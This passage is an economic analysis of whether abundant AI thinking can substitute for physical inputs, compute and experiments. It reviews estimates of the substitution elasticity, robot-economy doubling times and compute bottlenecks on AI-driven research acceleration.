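A σ estimated at today's prices can also be too low. Suppose a car company can approve a new design in two ways. The usual way takes $500 of thinking and $500 of physical testing. The other replaces most of the tests with very detailed simulations and takes $50,000 of thinking and $50 of testing. At today's prices, the second way costs about fifty times as much, so nobody uses it and it doesn't appear in the data.

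If the supply of thinking doubles while the test budget stays at $500, the company can approve less than 1% more designs, and an economist would conclude that thinking can hardly replace testing. A tenfold increase in thinking raises approvals by only 8%, and a hundredfold increase nearly doubles them. After a thousandfold increase, the company can simulate everything and approves ten times as many designs. A CES function fitted to the first doubling would have predicted almost no gain.

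Land once looked like a permanent bottleneck. In England before 1600, wages rose only when the population fell, because a larger population meant more workers sharing the same fields. Between 1750 and 1800 the population grew by about 45%, which under medieval conditions would have cut wages by more than a quarter. Instead, wages roughly held steady and then rose quickly after 1800, while land rents hardly rose. One likely reason is that coal and steam engines took over work that had required woodland and pasture. Data from 1600 could not have shown how easily coal would replace land. But coal was itself a physical input, and the change took generations.

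In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organization Coefficient Giving, assumes that robots and AI can replace workers at about 8% of today's wages. Some older, more labor-intensive production methods would then become cheaper than modern ones, which firms chose because labor was expensive. For example, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery could make steel more cheaply than a 2017 mill with five workers and far more equipment.

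Binder took production methods from US records for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 and let a model economy choose the cheapest one for each of a set of comparable goods, such as aluminum and electricity. When the choice was limited to the most reliably comparable goods, the economy's shortest possible doubling time fell from about nine and a half months to about seven and a half. The gain is modest, but factories have actually used these methods. Binder also tried the usual approach, a CES function with a published σ, but warned against taking the results too seriously because the published values were estimated from small wage differences, while the calculation covers a collapse in the price of labor.

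The historical methods replace machines with robot labor, so they don't show that thinking can replace physical inputs, and no theory guarantees that firms will find methods that make this substitution. In Jones's model, searching among recipes brings σ to one. But *A new class of production functions and an argument against purely labor-augmenting* derives a CES function from a similar search, so σ could stay below one however many recipes researchers find. As in Houthakker's model, the answer depends on how many unused methods need a lot of thought and little else, and today's data contain almost no information about that.

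### Why physical growth can matter more than σ

Even a forecaster who knew σ at every input mix would need to know how fast the physical input grows, because the output ceiling rises with it. Suppose each input starts with half of income and cognitive input doubles every year for ten years, reaching about a thousand times its starting level. If σ is 0.5 and the physical input grows 3% a year, output reaches about 2.7 times its starting level. If the physical input grows 20% a year, output reaches about 12 times its starting level. The table shows other cases.

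| Yearly growth of physical input | Physical input after ten years | Output if σ is 0.3 | Output if σ is 0.5 | Output if σ is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 20 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 32 |
| 20% | 6.2 | 8.3 | 12 | 56 |
| 100% | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

When σ is 0.5 or lower, the growth of the physical input matters more than σ. Raising that growth from 3% to 20% multiplies the result by more than four, while raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 multiplies it by only about 1.5. In the bottom row, σ makes no difference because both inputs grow equally fast.

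Physical growth also determines how fast output grows after the initial boost. With a σ of 0.5 and 3% physical growth, output more than doubles in the first five years, but in the tenth year it grows by only 3.1%.

As Trammell and Patel argue, extra machines are worth much less while they still need workers to run them. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) points out that Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest only replaces worn-out equipment. An economy with robot workers could reinvest far more. Trammell and Korinek conclude that this would dramatically raise growth even if people still did all the research.

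### How fast could machines copy themselves?

Binder's estimates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* use US government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Combined with data on equipment, the tables show how much steel, electricity, machinery and floor space each of 398 industries needs to produce a dollar of output. Binder's calculation replaces the workers with robots and computers, then finds the mix of industries that would reproduce its own equipment fastest if it reinvested everything. In a simplified version with only one kind of machine, if each machine makes 0.6 new machines a year after allowing for wear, the number of machines grows 60% a year.

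The next table shows how the doubling time changes as Binder adds more realistic assumptions. Each row includes the assumptions above it.

| Assumption added | Years to double at today's operating hours | Years to double if plants run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Labor is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| The economy must build its own robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and energy need more equipment | 1.4 | 1.0 |
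| Buildings and equipment take time to install | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Robots make little difference because Binder expects them to be cheap. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people earning $30 an hour pays for itself in about six weeks. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the round-the-clock doubling time in the second row would rise from 0.9 to 1.5 years.

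Binder's calculation assumes that every industry uses its inputs in fixed proportions, so σ between them is zero. That is the worst case under the output-ceiling argument, yet the modeled economy still doubles every one to three years. The ceiling applies only when some input stays fixed, and this economy can make more of every input, including its workers.

Growth would start more slowly because today's economy produces the wrong mix of goods for fast growth. Machinery is about 1% of US output and would be 17% in Binder's fastest-growing mix. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the transition to that mix while keeping people's consumption at or above its current level. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the essential industries to expand, because power stations need so much equipment. If the economy reinvests half of its output and new equipment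 takes half a year to become useful, utilities take 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 to double again. The first doubling corresponds to growth of about 17% a year, close to the 20% in the example above.

Input-output tables are also local measurements that record what industries bought at 2017 prices and scale. Binder applies them to an economy where machinery has 16 times its current share. Leontief's tables have a good record on smaller extrapolations. In 1945, they predicted America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. But projecting a familiar economy five years ahead is much easier than projecting one run by robots.

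### Materials, energy and chips

Fast growth would use up the easiest deposits of raw materials. Binder estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment per ton over the first several doublings. This would hardly slow growth, because mining is only about 1% of output. Oil is a more serious problem because, with current methods, building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would exhaust most of the world's oil reserves.

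An economy could switch to electricity, but it would grow more slowly. With solar panels and four hours of battery storage at projected 2030 prices, Binder's estimated doubling time rises from 0.9 to 1.5 years, before allowing for construction delays and consumption. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply. Binder agreed and added that batteries can be expensive, so the doubling time would probably be longer than 1.5 years.

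Other readers expected advanced computer chips to be the tightest bottleneck, because chip factories are complex and depend on specialized equipment with long delivery times. Binder replied that chips would be a small part of the equipment that the economy needs, but acknowledged that the input-output tables might hide a chip bottleneck inside a larger industry. That concern seems right, because the tables measure how many dollars of chips an industry buys, which doesn't show how quickly a handful of suppliers could expand.

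Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and that people have built on only 1 or 2% of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow about a hundredfold before land or energy stopped it, even if efficiency never improved. That would take about 18 years at 30% growth a year, or less than seven if the economy doubled every year. These limits would probably end a period of very fast growth rather than prevent it.

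### If robots arrive late

Binder's strongest assumption is that machines can do all the physical work. The argument is that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, since people have remotely controlled machines for decades to handle radioactive material or perform surgery. This is plausible, but nobody has yet run an industrial supply chain this way.

Binder expects only a delay if a few tasks resist automation. When people still have to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen can move to it, and production can grow twentyfold before labor runs short. That again depends on how many displaced workers can move into physical jobs.

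Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue in *The Industrial Explosion* that an earlier stage, in which AI directs human workers, could alone raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the ceiling formula with equal starting shares, output can rise tenfold without extra physical input only if σ is above about 0.77, near the top of the range that seems likely for the first decade. If office workers moved into factories, physical input would rise and the required σ would fall, but a tenfold rise still looks optimistic.

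*The Industrial Explosion* places full automation at a later stage. It tentatively estimates that, with current physical technology and abundant AI, robots could double in number about once a year. The most recent doubling took six years. Robots could do only a few tasks during that period, so it probably understates how fast they would multiply if they could do most tasks, but it also means that yearly doubling has no precedent.

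### Delays that models leave out

In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu disagree about how far to trust these calculations. Clancy, an economist, thinks growth models become less reliable the further they get from the experience economists built them to explain, because a simplification that was harmless may stop being so. The two defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's average rate for a decade or more. Clancy put the chance of this at 10 to 20%, even if AI could do most human tasks. Besiroglu put it at about 65%.

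Clancy expects many small delays to add up. Crops take a season to grow, drug trials have to wait for diseases to progress, and a robot may learn a trade no faster than an apprentice if it can only get data by doing the job. Builders need permits and professionals need licenses. None of these would stop growth on its own, but the industries they slow would gradually make up more of the economy.

Besiroglu replies that abundant AI could shorten many of the waits. Engineers could test a hundred rocket designs at once instead of one a year, and better simulations could replace some tests. A shortage of a material would matter only if the economy really needed it, had no substitute and could not expand the supply about tenfold. Few materials seem likely to meet all three conditions. But engineers would still have to build the hundred rockets, so physical inputs still limit how much waiting AI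 can avoid.

Clancy's best evidence is that machines took over an enormous range of work during the twentieth century while US growth stayed near 2% a year. Besiroglu answers that earlier machines replaced people in a few tasks at a time, whereas AI might take over many at once, and that computing power can expand much faster than a workforce. Both could be right about their own cases, because past automation never made it possible to manufacture workers.

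Some of the fastest growth on record came when countries copied methods that already existed elsewhere. China grew about 10% a year for long periods and near 15% in single years. Building automated factories from existing designs would resemble that kind of growth more than the invention of new technology. So 10% a year is a reasonable guess for growth in the physical input if robots work well but investors and builders respond about as they did in China. With a σ of 0.5, output would then be about five times as high after ten years. Growth of 20% a year for a decade would require something closer to Binder's transition, starting immediately.

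## Estimates made on AI itself

AI research is the only field where economists have tried to measure something close to the elasticity that forecasters need. The cognitive input is research done by people or AI systems. The physical input is compute, the hardware that runs their experiments, such as training a small model to test a new method. The output is the pace at which algorithms improve.

Forecasters care about this case because AI progress could speed up further progress. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who then find better algorithms. How far this loop could go without new chips depends partly on how well thinking can replace experiments.

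### A number borrowed from factories

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that the loop would stop before algorithms became ten times as efficient. They based this on a σ of 0.7, an early estimate by Oberfield and Raval for capital and labor in US manufacturing, because they knew of no good estimate for AI research.

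With equal starting shares, a σ of 0.7 caps output at 5 times its current level. Output here is the speed of research, so the cap doesn't determine how far algorithms can improve. Their efficiency has recently tripled roughly every year. At five times that pace, it would rise about 240-fold in a year if new ideas stayed as easy to find. If instead each doubling of efficiency makes the next one twice as hard, then even with unlimited AI researchers from the first day, algorithms would be about 6.5 times as efficient after one year and 12 times after two. By the fifth year, they would be improving by only about 24% a year. Epoch AI's conclusion is roughly right in that case, but it depends on ideas getting harder to find as much as on σ.

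Erdil and Barnett also note that, of the software fields they compared, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each three- to fourfold a year. As they acknowledge, this suggests that experiments matter but doesn't show whether researchers could replace experiments.

### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson replied to Epoch AI in his Forethought paper. Besides the arguments about adapting to new input mixes and extrapolating too far, he gives several reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research than in factories.

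Estimates from factories describe what happens when firms hire more workers, whereas AI could also supply smarter and faster ones. How much this matters is a guess. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median answer was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best employee instead of a typical one. If they are right, better staff alone could exceed the fivefold limit. But better researchers may get more out of each experiment, which has the same effect as having more chips and would raise the limit without changing σ.

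Another reason is that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of AI capability on the same chips, so the supposedly fixed input grows too. A skeptic could reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and that their number stays fixed. Davidson answers that the number the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

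This is his best evidence because it rests on measured trends. However, total compute also grew enormously over those years, so laboratories could run many more small experiments. The trend therefore suggests that small experiments can replace large ones, which is different from showing that thinking can replace chips.

Davidson's own estimate rests mostly on judgment. He finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they would speed it up less than thirtyfold. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers and on a list of what abundant thinking could do, such as designing better experiments, stopping failed ones early and optimizing every piece of software. From these maximum speedups he infers that ρ, the exponent in the CES function, is probably between −0.2 and 0 (a σ between 0.83 and 1). He concludes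 that compute probably wouldn't limit the loop in its early stages, and gives a 10 to 40% chance that efficiency rises at least 100,000-fold within a year with no new hardware.

The two ends of his range give different results even in the early stages. A thousandfold rise in cognitive labor makes research 10 times as fast at a ρ of −0.2 and 32 times as fast at a ρ of 0.

Davidson also assumes equal starting shares, and this assumption matters about as much as σ. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of training AI models. If labor's starting share is a third instead of a half, the top speed at a ρ of −0.2 falls from 32 to 7.6, which Davidson would consider implausibly low. A top speed of 30 would then require a σ of about 0.9.

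One critic of both calculations explains why the starting share can't be chosen freely, using an imagined world with today's chips and a single slow researcher, Bob. With a σ of 0.7 and equal shares, no number of extra researchers could make progress more than five times as fast as Bob does alone, yet today's laboratories are surely much faster than that. People are so scarce in Bob's world that nearly all the gains would come from adding more of them, so labor's starting share should be close to one. A ceiling therefore means little unless the forecaster has measured the share at the actual starting point.

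### Two estimates from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate from AI companies' own data. They ran the usual regression, with compute in place of capital, on 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

Most of the data required some guesswork:

- For labor, they used estimates of total staff, which don't separate researchers from salespeople.
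- For wages, they used financial statements from DeepMind and from OpenAI's early years, and filled the gaps with job postings, salary websites and news reports.
- For the price of compute, they used the cost of renting the chips that each company was probably using, divided by the number of calculations those chips can do.
- For research compute, they took Epoch AI's estimates of the compute used to train each company's models and multiplied them by one third. This ratio comes from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, and they applied it to every company and year.

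σ was estimated in two ways, which differ in the inputs used to produce better algorithms. In the compute version, the inputs are researchers and raw computing power. In the frontier version, they are researchers and full-size experiments, each of which needs as much compute as one of the company's current training runs. If training runs become four times as large, each experiment needs four times the compute.

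A single year's purchases can give a σ above or below 1, depending on whether they are measured in compute or in full-size experiments. Suppose computing gets 40% cheaper while wages stay the same, and a laboratory doubles its staff and quadruples both its research compute and the size of its training runs. Compute per employee has doubled while labor has become 67% more expensive relative to compute, which gives a σ of about 1.4. But the laboratory can run only as many full-size experiments as before, so experiments per employee have halved while the price of each has risen 2.4-fold, which gives a σ of about 0.8.

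The gap is much wider in Whitfill and Wu's data. The compute version gives a σ of 2.58, which would make researchers and compute strong substitutes. The frontier version gives −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The two regressions differ only in that the frontier version also controls for training compute.

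The frontier estimate is less informative than it seems because research compute is always one third of training compute in these data. The number of full-size experiments a company can run therefore never changes, and the number of experiments per employee varies only with staff numbers. In effect, the regression tests whether companies had fewer employees when labor was expensive relative to compute, given the size of their training runs, and it shows hardly any relationship. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this estimate could be badly wrong if the one-third ratio has changed over time.

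The compute estimate has a similar weakness. It treats nearly all the growth in compute per employee as a response to cheaper chips, but companies also built larger models because they worked better and investors funded them. Growth for those reasons would have made σ look high even if thinking could hardly replace experiments.

The table converts the estimates into research speeds, assuming that labor and compute start with equal shares and that compute (or the number of full-size experiments) stays fixed.

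| Estimate | σ | Speed of research if cognitive labor rises 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, borrowed from manufacturing | 0.7 | 4.5 |
| Davidson, low end | 0.83 | 10 |
| Davidson, high end | 1 | 32 |
| Whitfill and Wu, compute version | 2.58 | 330 |
| Compute version, 2020 onward only | 1.49 | 160 |
| Compute version, different compute prices | 0.89 | 16 |
| Whitfill and Wu, frontier version | about 0 | 1 |

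Whitfill and Wu's frontier version gives complements in every check, with σ near or below zero. Their compute version gives substitutes in the main estimate, but σ falls to 0.89, which implies complements, when they change how they calculate compute prices. The estimate for 2020 onward, with a standard error of about 0.65, is also too imprecise to rule out a σ of one. Whitfill and Wu nonetheless describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar.

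The estimate from the frontier version is also less precise than its standard error of 0.18 suggests. When Whitfill and Wu allow for the guesswork in their data, the standard error rises to 0.42. The usual 95% confidence interval would then extend up to about 0.7, the value Epoch AI borrowed.

### What readers objected to

When Whitfill and Wu first posted their results online, one reader pointed out that the data greatly understate research spending. The research compute they estimated for OpenAI would have cost about $30 million in 2024, but the company spent at least $1 billion. Whitfill and Wu replied that this kind of error doesn't bias σ as long as it is uncorrelated with relative prices. They are right, but nobody knows whether that condition holds.

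Later evidence raises the same doubt about the one-third ratio. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, of which only about a tenth went to the final training runs of models it released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports shares of about 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and similar work. At OpenAI, this other spending was about nine times the cost of the final runs, rather than a third of it. Both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates would stay the same if this ratio were constant at nine, but not if it rose or fell with chip prices. The figures cover about one year per company, so they can't show whether the ratio changed.

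Another reader doubted the regression's assumption that the companies minimize costs. He guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would speed up its progress by 50%, while doubling its chips would speed it up by only 18%. A cost-minimizing company that believed this would spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on chips, but Anthropic spends more on chips. Either the guess is wrong or something stops the company from hiring more, such as difficulty absorbing new staff quickly. Whitfill and Wu agreed that such hiring difficulties could bias their estimate.

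The most important objection concerns what σ implies. Whitfill and Wu's model improves algorithms according to

growth in A per year = θ · A^φ · F(research compute, cognitive labor)^λ

A is the efficiency of algorithms, F is the CES function, and θ is a constant. φ reflects how past progress affects the difficulty of further progress, and λ reflects how much researchers duplicate each other's work. If σ is below one and compute is fixed, F has a ceiling. Progress then accelerates only if φ is above one, meaning ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu find a φ above one implausible because human researchers alone could then have started an explosion.

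But one reader pointed out that when better algorithms double A, the same chips can support twice as many experiments as well as twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs to F then double, so F doubles whatever σ is. Progress accelerates if φ + λ is above one, a condition Whitfill and Wu had applied only when σ was above one. They agreed, and added that σ still matters if efficiency grows faster for one input than for the other.

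This argument also weakens the compute estimate, because the cost of computing fell even faster than chip prices. Including efficiency gains in both the price and the quantity of compute moves the estimate from 2.58 toward one.

The objection does not hold if experiments have to be full-size, because more efficient algorithms then make the largest training runs more powerful too, and the number of full-size experiments stays the same. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Researchers could test this fairly directly by checking how many of the methods that helped in small training runs also help in much larger ones.

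Whitfill and Wu originally favored the frontier version, reasoning that controlling for training compute shouldn't change the estimate if raw computing power were all that mattered. They also noted that this argument isn't conclusive, and the later paper doesn't choose between the two versions.

### Evidence from 2026

By September 2026, Whitfill and Wu had written *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with Cunningham and six others. The paper calls Whitfill and Wu's earlier findings inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues leave σ aside for the moment and examine how much improvements in AI now speed up research. They measure AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if one extra point on the index made research at least 15% more productive.

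Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from a model generation about 16 points above the one available in early 2025, when the gain was probably close to zero. That comes to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure an overestimate but think the gain per point is rising.

The 15% threshold is uncertain. It assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that research inputs grow at the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. In their formula, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9%.

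This approach avoids the need to know σ only for the present. As AI adds more thinking to the same chips, σ determines how quickly the benefit of further thinking shrinks. To measure it, Cunningham and colleagues propose giving teams random amounts of labor and compute. Since this would be expensive, they suggest using AI labor in place of human labor, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

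Asking managers how much faster progress would be with twice as many researchers would probably reveal little about σ. If labor and compute have equal shares, doubling researchers alone speeds up progress by 33% at a σ of 0.5, 41% at 1 and 46% at 2, and few managers could tell these apart. With ten times the researchers, progress is 1.8, 3.2 and 4.3 times as fast. AI labor makes the tenfold experiment much more practical, since a company can run ten times as many agents for a month but can't hire ten times as many people. But a month-long test would measure short-run substitution, before teams had found new ways of working.

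The companies' own figures don't yet separate the effect of coding agents from that of compute. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI said the rise coincided with wider use of its coding agent and with more available compute, so either could explain it.

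OpenAI also reported that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Agents and experiments run on similar chips, so how a company divides its chips between them could eventually be good evidence on σ. If agents get cheaper to run and their share keeps growing, that suggests agents and experiments are substitutes. But the share started near zero, and the agents had only recently become good enough to use, so the early growth mostly reflects agents taking over tasks from people.

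As of October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) modeled only how AI replaces human researchers. It left the role of experimental compute to future research, but noted that compute could be a strong complement to research labor.

### From freelancers to AI

Data on what ordinary firms buy are better, but they bear on a different question. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens 2026) uses payment records from Ramp, which manages business expenses, to track what thousands of US firms spent between 2021 and 2025 on online freelance marketplaces, such as Upwork and Fiverr, and on AI from OpenAI and Anthropic. The marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the two AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that used these marketplaces in the spring of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

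These totals don't show that AI replaced the freelancers, so Stevens compared firms by how heavily they had relied on freelancers before ChatGPT. The heavy users cut freelance spending the most and increased AI spending the most. They spent about 3 cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance spending. For a less dependent group, the figure was 30 cents, though the effect was statistically significant only in the last quarter.

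The 3-cent figure probably overstates the savings. Stevens notes that the heaviest users' spending on freelancers was unusually high in late 2021, so some of the fall may be a return to normal. The records also don't include some of the cost of using AI, such as extra engineers.

It isn't an elasticity either, because Stevens observes only spending, not prices and quantities. Still, a fall in spending on freelancers alongside a rise in spending on AI suggests that the two are gross substitutes, as one would expect for writing, coding and design.

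However, freelancers and AI both supply cognitive work, so Stevens's results don't show whether either can replace physical inputs. A firm that replaces a freelance copywriter with a chatbot still needs the same warehouse and trucks.

We could learn something about physical inputs from the records if they covered all the cognitive work a firm buys. If that work got cheaper and its total share of spending fell, cognitive and physical inputs would probably be complements. The firms most dependent on freelancers seem to fit this, since they spent only 3 cents on AI for each dollar they saved on freelancers. But across all the firms, the share of spending that went to freelancers and AI together rose from 0.66% to about 3%, which suggests the opposite. Neither pattern is conclusive, because AI also does work that salaried employees used to do, and card payments and invoices probably leave out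 most salaries. With data on payroll, equipment, materials and shipping for the same firms, an economist could check whether those that adopted AI needed fewer physical inputs per dollar of sales.
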